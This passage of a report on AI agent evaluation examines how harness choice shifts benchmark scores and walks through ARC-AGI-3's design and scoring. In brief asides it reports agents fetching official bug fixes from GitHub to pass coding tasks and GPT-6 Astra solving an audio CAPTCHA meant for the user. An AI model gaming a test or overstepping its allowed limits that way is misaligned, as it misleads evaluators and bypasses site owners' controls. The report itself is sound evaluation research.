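Designers can test the simulated customer's effect on scores separately from the grader's by running every agent with customer models from two developers and keeping the grading the same. This requires new conversations, which regrading does not, so designers may have to use only a sample of tasks. They should publish the exact model that played the customer alongside the score, because a 20-point improvement over last year's result may be due only to a more helpful customer.

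## Choosing between one shared harness and each provider's own

The same model can score differently in different harnesses, even when the tasks, budget and grader are the same. According to Epoch AI, the choice of harness affects SWE-bench Verified scores more than any other choice. Some harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are products that a company builds around its own models, while others, such as mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, work with models from many companies. An evaluator can run every model in the same harness, run each model in its provider's own harness, or try several combinations.

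### How a harness changes a result

A harness affects a run from the first request because it adds its own text to the task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every request at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

These instructions can conflict with the task. In AssistantBench, agents are supposed to leave the answer blank if they can't find it, but the harness that Kapoor and colleagues used required them to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then wrote their reasons for abstaining, which the grader received as their answers. A harness can also reveal answers to the agent. One that came with τ-bench contained worked examples from the benchmark itself, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs.

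Harnesses also differ in their tools. mini-SWE-agent has only the command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files. More tools also give a model more ways to make mistakes. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses. In OpenHands, Kimi K3 often called the editing tool without supplying the text to insert. It avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

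In a long run, the record of earlier steps can outgrow what the model can read at once. Claude Code and OpenCode then shorten the record automatically, but mini-SWE-agent doesn't. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in it on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 11 attempts ended because the record had become too long. The model also failed most of these tasks in the other two harnesses, so this lowered mini-SWE-agent's score only slightly.

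Error handling can matter more. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in a picture. The command it used to start an image editor left the program waiting for input forever. In a harness called PI, shell commands have no default time limit, so the model received no further output and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after five minutes. The model worked out the cause, found that the program had luckily already saved the picture, checked it and passed. GPT-6 Astra had less trouble with PI because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands.

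Finally, the harness controls when a run ends. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because of Kimi's faulty editing calls, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. openJiuwen sends a standard message to continue if the model stops without declaring the task finished. In one task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA and asked the user to complete it. Two other harnesses ended the run at that point with a score of zero. openJiuwen told the model to continue, and it solved the audio version and passed the task, though many website owners would prefer that it leave the CAPTCHA to the user.

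### Three designs and the questions they answer

A single shared harness shows which model does better in that harness. Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models. It warns that customising the harness for each model makes direct comparison difficult and can turn into tuning for the test. A shared harness also lets outsiders repeat every run with only one program.

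However, the resulting ranking may not hold in another harness. The risk is greatest if the shared harness belongs to one of the companies in the comparison, because models can adapt to the harness they trained in. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

Testing each model in its provider's own harness shows what customers can get from each company's product. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real work came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and that METR's time horizons therefore miss it. But this design can't separate the model's contribution to a score from the harness's. Popular harnesses also release more than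 two versions a day, so a score may be hard to reproduce a month later.

A grid runs every model in every harness and shows whether the ranking depends on the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept both a grid and a single shared harness, as long as evaluators publish the details. What they reject is comparing scores from different, undisclosed harnesses. A grid's drawback is its cost, since three models in three harnesses need nine evaluations instead of three. (ARC-AGI-3, the subject of the next section, has results from two harnesses.)

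### Zhang and colleagues' grid

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the choice between comparable models does. To test this, they picked three models with almost the same score on a public coding leaderboard and built three harnesses:

- The minimal harness keeps the whole record of the run, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call.
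- The improved harness summarises older steps, offers fewer tools, explains errors more clearly and retries after temporary failures.
- The full harness also has the model check its work after each step, looks for repeated loops and can return to an earlier saved state.

Every combination attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of 50 steps. The table gives average pass rates in percent. Variances are in squared percentage points.

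| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's three scores have a mean of 58.2, so its variance across harnesses is

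$$\frac{(52.5-58.2)^2 + (56.5-58.2)^2 + (65.5-58.2)^2}{3} \approx 29.6.$$

The variance across harnesses averages 18.48 and the variance across models 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the order of two models reversed when the harness changed. With three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses, it reversed in six of nine comparisons. GLM-5.1, for example, was 2.5 points behind Kimi K2.6 in the improved harness and 5 points ahead in the full one.

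### What the grid can support

The grid is good evidence that the full harness is better than the minimal one. On the same tasks, every model scored between 8.5 and 13 points higher with the full harness, with an average gain of 10 points.

The reversals are much less certain. With 100 tasks and two runs, the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points if all 200 attempts count as independent, and more if the two runs of a task tend to give the same result. Eight of the nine gaps behind the reversals were 3 points or less, and two were only half a point.

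Using the same tasks in every cell reduces the standard error a little. If two models get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about 3.2 points with two independent runs, by the earlier formula for paired comparisons. That is still larger than eight of the nine gaps. The exception, GLM-5.1's 5-point lead in the full harness, is about 1.6 standard errors.

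Six reversals out of nine is also less impressive than it sounds. Six is the maximum, because two models can be in only two orders, so at least two of the three harnesses must agree on any pair. If the order of the three models in each harness were random, 47% of such grids would have all six reversals.

The reversals are more credible because the totals of the two runs never differed by more than one task in any cell. That is surprisingly stable. When Liu and Han repeated runs on a larger set of SWE-bench tasks, 6 to 8% of the results changed, which would typically make two runs of 100 tasks differ by two or three. If Zhang and colleagues' scores really are that stable, the order of the models on these 100 tasks did depend on the harness, though it could be different on another 100 tasks.

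The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They selected models for being nearly equal and designed the minimal harness to lack useful features, so the ratio was likely to be high. If they had replaced Kimi K2.6 with a model that scored 20 points below GPT-5.4 in every harness, the variance across models would have averaged 86 and the ratio would have been 0.2. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to comparable models and don't claim that 7.8 applies elsewhere.

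More importantly, most of the variance across harnesses isn't bias. The nine scores have a total variance of 19.0, which splits into three parts:

| Source | Squared points |
|---|---|
| Differences between the harnesses' averages | 16.7 |
| Differences between the models' averages | 0.6 |
| Particular models doing better or worse in particular harnesses | 1.8 |

If a better harness raises every model's score by 10 points, the ranking stays the same. Only the 1.8 squared points in the last row can come from a harness helping some models more than others, and some of that is noise. The harness can therefore be the main influence on the scores and still have little effect on the ranking.

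### Large effects and small ones

Other evaluations have found harness effects of about the same size or larger. According to a leaderboard from the company Morph, cited by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The top six models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. These scores come from public leaderboards rather than a controlled experiment, so other settings may also have differed. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

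The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor et al.) found even larger gaps when it compared harnesses built for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose one. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 46% in the specialised harness and 12% in the general one. Specialised harnesses scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on that benchmark and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench.

Their results on web tasks are more worrying for anyone who wants a neutral shared harness. Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so using either as the shared harness would favour one company.

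Other studies found that the harness had little effect on scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero. But tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, a harness that uses more tokens can score lower as a result.

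METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with the simpler harnesses that METR normally uses. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of acting and reading the result, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and carries out the highest-rated one. To see how much depended on chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

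This weakens the essay's case against METR, and a reply under the essay makes the same point. METR suggests that companies design Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work, but nobody does so during METR's tasks. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to answer. METR also thinks that small changes to its versions of both products might have moderately improved the results. Because METR's time horizons have wide confidence intervals, a moderate advantage could have gone undetected.

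### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is noise, because most studies run each combination of model and harness only once. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the result of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run. Switching models changed 26%. Averaged over all seven models, no harness was detectably better than another.

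They also show that a single run can suggest a harness effect that doesn't appear in another run. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points.

Gaps of 30 or 40 points are too large to be noise, and some arise because a harness doesn't work properly with a particular model or benchmark. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a coding benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses and found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose. In paired runs, the causes included trouble choosing tools.

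Weaker models also seem to depend more on the harness. In Yao and colleagues' study, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 5.0 to 9.5 points for the other nine models, and models with higher average scores tended to vary less. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses and second in the other. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, or replaced Claude Code with a version from a year earlier, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one.

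The choice of models explains the sharpest apparent contradiction, which is between Zhang and colleagues' result and that of *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its provider's own. They concluded that the model matters more than the harness, since the estimated range was 45.1 points across models and 8.7 across harnesses. Zhang and colleagues found a harness effect of nearly the same size, 10 points, but they chose three models that were almost tied, while Shi and colleagues' models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6.

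A shared harness is therefore good enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but it is less reliable when two models are a few points apart, because a particular model and harness can work badly together. OpenCode lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 8 to 9 points on Liu and Han's larger set of tasks. A likely reason is that OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a length limit cuts off its reply. This happened in 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, though the difference was less than 2 points on the larger set.

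Evaluators can look for such problems without running a grid by counting, for each model, how many runs ended because of a cut-off reply, a command that never returned, a faulty tool call or an overfull record. If one model has far more of these than the others, the harness may be lowering its score. Whether that is unfair depends on the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Most agents need to call tools correctly in their work, but they don't usually need to cope with a harness that silently drops half a reply.

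### Whether the provider's own harness is the best one

Using each provider's own harness makes sense only if the model performs best with it, and often it doesn't. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses, the provider's own harness outperformed OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and mini-SWE-agent in only 6 of 20.

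*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of AI research tasks, found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code finished in the same order whether they all used Claude Code, all used OpenCode, or each used its provider's own harness. The main difference was that GPT-5.5 and Kimi gave more consistent results outside Claude Code.

An evaluator who wants to know what the best system can do should therefore try several harnesses. But reporting the highest score overstates the result, because that score is partly luck. If four harnesses are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest score will on average be about one standard error too high. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and publishing its score on another.

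Yao and colleagues found that choosing a separate harness for each model, rather than using one for all, raised the share of new tasks that agents completed fully by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. Average scores, which include partial credit, hardly changed. That is a small gain for a much more complicated evaluation, unless the agents' scores are close or the goal is to find out whether something is possible at all.

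### When the harness does the model's work

A harness can also hide differences between models by doing the difficult parts itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes an extreme case in its own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download trade records page by page from an unreliable service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records.

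The original harness did all of this automatically. The model only filled in a few blanks, such as which data to request. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a simple script without any language model got 96.8. In a later test with seven models, from Llama-3.3-70B to Claude Fable 5, all seven submitted the same data every time.

The grader was also faulty. It checked the submission's format and the agent's description of its work, but not whether the records were correct, so invented records got the same score as the real ones, 98.7 points.

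To separate the two problems, the study ran the seven models on a task with duplicate records, using both the original harness and one that left every decision to the model. It then graded each submission in two ways:

| | Original grader | Grader that checks the records |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | All seven models tie at 0.99 | All seven models tie at 1.00 |
| Harness that leaves the decisions to the model | Scores from 0.00 to 0.95 | Scores from 0.00 to 1.00 |

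Improving only the grader changed nothing, because there were no differences between the models to measure. With only the new harness, the models' scores spread out, but the original grader still gave Llama 0.52 for records that were all wrong. With both changes, four models got full marks, GPT-4o scored 0.40, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored 0.

Because the new harness left everything to the model, it also measured clerical work as well as judgement. The model had to write out the complete list of records, and some of the zeros came from failures at this step. In another test, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when the harness wrote the file, but submitted nothing useful when it had to write the file itself.

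Designers can avoid both mistakes by listing the decisions involved in the ability they want to test and checking that the harness leaves these to the model. If ComtradeBench is meant to test how models deal with an unreliable service, the model has to decide when to retry, while the harness can write the file. Designers can check this quickly by replacing the model with a simple script. If the score barely falls, most of it comes from the harness.

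### What to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score should come with a "harness card", a description of the harness in seven parts. The last column shows how they filled it in for their full harness:

| Part | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | List of tools, their descriptions, form of error messages | Only relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
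| Context | Maximum length, rules for summarising and retrieving earlier steps | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved steps |
| Scheduling | Order of actions, retries, stopping rule | Up to three attempts, can go back three saved states |
| Observability | Which records of the run evaluators keep | Full logs, last ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on the model's output | Self-checks, output validation, detection of loops |
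| Governance | Permissions and human approval | List of permitted tools |

A provider's own harness that includes web search could beat a shared harness without it simply by finding more answers online. When Liu and Han first let agents use the web, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix for the bug from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the internet.

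The card should also include the harness's exact version. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found that token use nearly doubled with no significant improvement in scores. Evaluators can't see everything the card requires for a closed product such as Claude Code, but they can still record the version, the settings and the requests the product sends to the model.

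Disclosing the differences between harnesses doesn't remove the bias they cause. A card may show that one harness retries failed calls and another doesn't, but readers can't calculate from this how much the difference changes each model's score.

### The smallest useful grid

To measure the bias, evaluators need at least two models and two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the tasks, environment, grader, model settings and stopping rules the same in all four combinations, and choosing harnesses that differ in a way that should matter, such as how they handle errors or shorten the record. Both should be harnesses that people would use, because testing a deliberately poor one mainly shows that poor harnesses exist.

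Four of Li and colleagues' results on the 63 tasks they used from Terminal-Bench 4 form such a grid:

| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude's lead | +7.9 points | −30.2 points |

Changing the harness shifted the gap between the two models by 38.1 points. Treating the four runs as independent gives a standard error of about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole shift. But Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, less than one standard error. The grid therefore shows that PI suits GPT-6 Astra much better than Claude, but not which model is better in OpenHands. Both models are among the strongest in the study, so even a strong model can be sensitive to the harness.

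Smaller shifts need more tasks. If two models get different results on a share $d$ of the tasks in each harness, the standard error of the shift with one run per cell is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}}.$$

With $d = 20\%$, a shift of 10 points equals two standard errors with 160 tasks, and a shift of 5 points with 640.

Each cell should have at least two runs, so evaluators can compare the effect of changing the harness with the effect of repeating the run. For 160 tasks that makes 1,280 attempts, which would cost about $2,600 at the $2 an attempt that Kapoor and colleagues paid. Evaluators can save money by running this grid only for the two models whose order matters most and using one shared harness for the rest of the leaderboard.

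Some evaluators instead run every model in a shared harness and in its provider's own, as Shi and colleagues did. With models from two companies, this also produces four scores, but from three harnesses. The scores show whether the models rank the same when each runs in its provider's harness. If the ranking changes, the scores can't show whether one provider's harness is better in general or only suits its own model. To find out, evaluators have to run the models in each other's harnesses, as *SciWorkBench* (2026) did with four models in both Claude Code and Codex. Neither harness was consistently better for all four.

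If the same model leads in both harnesses by more than the noise, evaluators can publish the shared-harness ranking with some confidence. If the models change places and the shift is too large to be chance, they should publish the score for each harness separately, because an average would depend on which harnesses they included. On Terminal-Bench 4, for example, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude by 11 points on the average of OpenHands and PI, but replacing PI with each model's own harness would put Claude slightly ahead.

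## A worked example: ARC-AGI-3 from design to saturation

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, launched it in March 2026. The best model scored 0.5% at launch. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

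The ARC Prize Foundation began by defining the ability it wanted to test. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In each game, an agent has to explore, build a model of how the game works, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it.

### The games

A game shows the agent a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent chooses one action, sees the new grid and chooses again. The possible actions are at most five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing moves while the agent is thinking, so slow models aren't at a disadvantage. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and need only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things fall.

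The designers intended difficulty to come from combining ideas. Every game has several mechanics and at least six levels, and the later levels require the player to use what the earlier ones taught. The designers rejected games that only scale up a single idea, as a generated scheduling task does when it just adds more empty slots. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols. In a test that let it write code, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols.

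The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

The designers also checked that levels were hard to win by luck. They mapped the states a player can reach in a level and estimated how often random actions would win, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. The chance for the first level of the game ls20 is 1 in 355, about 28 times the limit, so the rule evidently doesn't apply to first levels. Those serve as tutorials, and the designers accept that a random player may occasionally get through one. Later levels had to remain unbeaten after a million random steps.

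A preview competition in summer 2025 showed why these precautions were needed. The two best entries searched as many actions as possible to find a winning combination. The winner, a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. No leading language model came close to that score on the full benchmark at launch.

### What people could do

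The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who had no special training. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game once, and half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people completed every level.

The foundation therefore describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, though a typical person may not be able to solve all of it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and solved the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players who tried r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

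The rule of two solvers is also fairly lenient. If only one person in five can solve a game, the chance that at least two out of ten do so is 62%. Even a game that only one person in ten can solve passes 26% of the time. The rule is adequate for showing that a game can be solved, but it is weaker support for the foundation's claim that the games are easy for humans.

### From actions to a score

The score measures how many actions an agent needs compared with people. Thinking, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and takes the middle one as the baseline, or the slower of the middle two. If $h$ is this baseline and $a$ the agent's number of actions, the score for the level is

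$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. Because the ratio is squared, blind searching earns almost no credit.

The limit of 1.15 needs checking, because the paper contradicts itself. Its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring, which allows a level score of 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the current documentation, sets the maximum at 1.15, so the formula above applies the limit after squaring. An agent reaches it with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. (The paper's formula also assumes five levels per game, although its own design rules require at least six.)

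Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the game's score is the weighted average. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. An invented game with six levels shows how this works:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (1.56 without the limit) |
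| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 50 | not completed | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 11.67 out of 21, so the agent gets 56% for the game. An agent that completed only five of the six levels would get at most 15/21, or 71%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

To save money, the foundation decided at launch to stop an agent once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level. It called the effect on scores negligible, since such a level would earn at most 4% anyway. That is right for the level itself, but the levels come in a fixed order, so if stopping the agent ends its game, the agent also loses every later level. The agent in the table would then have been stopped after 50 actions on level 2 and scored 5% instead of 56%.

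The baseline is least reliable on the last levels, which count most toward the score. Only two people finished bp35, so the baseline for its ninth and last level, worth a fifth of the game's score, is the number of actions the slower one took.

In April 2026 the foundation made the scoring a little more generous by changing the baseline and the limit per level. The baseline had been the second-best player, which made luck too important in at least one level where an early choice could rule out the shortest solution. The limit per level had been 100%, so a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but fell short of it on one still scored below 100%. The two changes raised scores by only about half a point.

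momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking". According to this forum post, the metric punishes any play below the human level and hides any play above it, so it comes close to a yes-or-no test of matching good human players. The accusation goes too far, because the foundation published its rules and the human data. But the two percentages do measure different things. One is the share of games that at least two people solved, and the other is an average score for efficiency. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The gap in March was still enormous, but it was about half as large as it looked.

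### Why the launch excluded special harnesses

At launch, every model got the same short prompt, an instruction to try to win the game it was playing. It had no tools, and its whole reply was included in its input on the next turn. The foundation called this testing without a harness, though the program that passes messages between the model and the game is a minimal shared harness.

The foundation mainly argued that a specially built harness can contain its designers' intelligence. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. It wanted to measure systems that were as unprepared for ARC-AGI-3 as a person walking into the testing centre for the first time.

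The foundation also had experimental evidence. Researchers at Duke University built a harness in which a model could search its own history with Python code. They developed it on three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and the foundation then tested it on the rest. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones.

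These two results don't support that conclusion very well. tr87 wasn't one of the three development games either, so the 97.1% is a success on a new game. bp35 may just be harder, since only 14% of the people who tried it solved it, compared with half for tr87. The experiment does show convincingly that Claude could read the grids and control the games, so its zero on tr87 had another cause.

Special harnesses soon made the public games useless for ranking the best systems. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, had three entries of 99% or more, the cheapest of which cost $400. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the model's official score on hidden games, while the 100% is for public ones, so NVIDIA's system may not account for the whole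 gain.

Results on hidden games are more informative. The foundation's annual competition requires systems to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-source model on one graphics card in nine hours. Its agents tried short series of actions and kept files of rules they had confirmed or ruled out. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winner scored 72.56%. Systems built for ARC-AGI-3 can therefore do well on games their designers have never seen. The foundation's main argument still holds, because such a system might be useless for anything other than ARC-AGI-3.

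### OpenAI's objection

In May 2026 the foundation looked into why models failed. It wrote down a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains.

OpenAI then read the runs of its newer model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had officially scored 7.8%, and blamed much of the confusion on the harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

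OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products and recommends them to evaluators who compare models.

The model's maker ran this test on only 25 games, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But MiniMax had found the same mechanism with M2 on customer service tasks, and neither setting gives the model any information about the games. The foundation's argument against special harnesses therefore doesn't apply to these settings. ARC Prize's own *Official Testing Policy* also provides a case for them, because it aims for the same procedure for people and AI, and human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

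### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it both ways on the 55 semi-private games, which it keeps secret but has to send to the model's maker during a test. The "Standard" harness is the shared one, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long records. The foundation ran each version once at every level of reasoning effort:

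| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The adapter made far more difference than the effort setting. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest effort setting, 34 points more than its best score without it. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting. On the games Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens with it, probably because it didn't have to work out the game again before each move.

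In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.7 points higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. With 55 games, the standard error of that gap is at most about 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One possibility is that a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it thinks in private and the harness discards that thinking. Nobody has tested this, but anyone with access to the runs could compare the length of the notes in the two settings.

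The foundation published both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. The foundation now reports both scores and promises to label them.

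OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", a figure that critics attacked. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

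The article's title overstates the harness's share, though. Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's July experiment but scored only 38.3%, although on different games. Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol in the Standard harness and about 60 points higher with better memory, so most of the improvement came from the model in both cases.

The choice between the two scores depends on whether keeping good notes is part of intelligence, which the foundation's definition leaves open. Astra kept good notes, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the controls and the order of its planned moves. Someone who thinks an intelligent system should manage its own memory with whatever it is given will prefer the Standard score. A developer who wants to know how an agent would cope with an unfamiliar program will learn more from the adapter score, because the product will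 have those features.

### What the score could no longer show

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its score for that run was 98.6%, which looks just short of human level.

The score doesn't show this because it is capped. An agent that needs half the baseline number of actions has a squared ratio of 4, but its score for the level is capped at 1.15, and the score for the whole game is capped at 100%. An agent that matches the baseline on every level also gets 100%, as would a future model that needs only a quarter of the actions.

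The foundation set the limit so that a trick on one level couldn't outweigh the rest of the score, but a logarithmic score would have reduced that problem without putting the ceiling at the human level. The top of the scale could have been the fewest actions in which someone who already knows a game could finish it, which the foundation already estimates. First-time players can rarely match that number, so the scale would have left some room above Astra.

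The foundation's April statement that a perfect score means the AI matched the baseline on every level isn't quite right either. In a game with six levels, an agent that earns 1.15 on each of the first five can take 26% more actions than the baseline on the last one and still get 100%.

Once the leading models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people. For these models, the efficiency formula therefore adds less to a simple count of completed levels than the designers had hoped. They had expected efficiency to separate people from AI for longer, because they thought an AI system might solve a game but need many more actions to explore it.

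### Single runs and expensive exceptions

The foundation's policy is to run each test once and not to average scores. The gap between Astra's two harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort, far more than chance could produce, but small differences are unreliable with single runs. One game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points, so the adapter scores from 98.0% to 99.9% span about one game, which is too little to tell whether high effort is better than maximum. The headline figure of 99.9% is also the best of six runs, and a figure chosen that way tends to be slightly too high.

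Some models get fewer chances. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test that model on ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort level, where it scored 30.16%.

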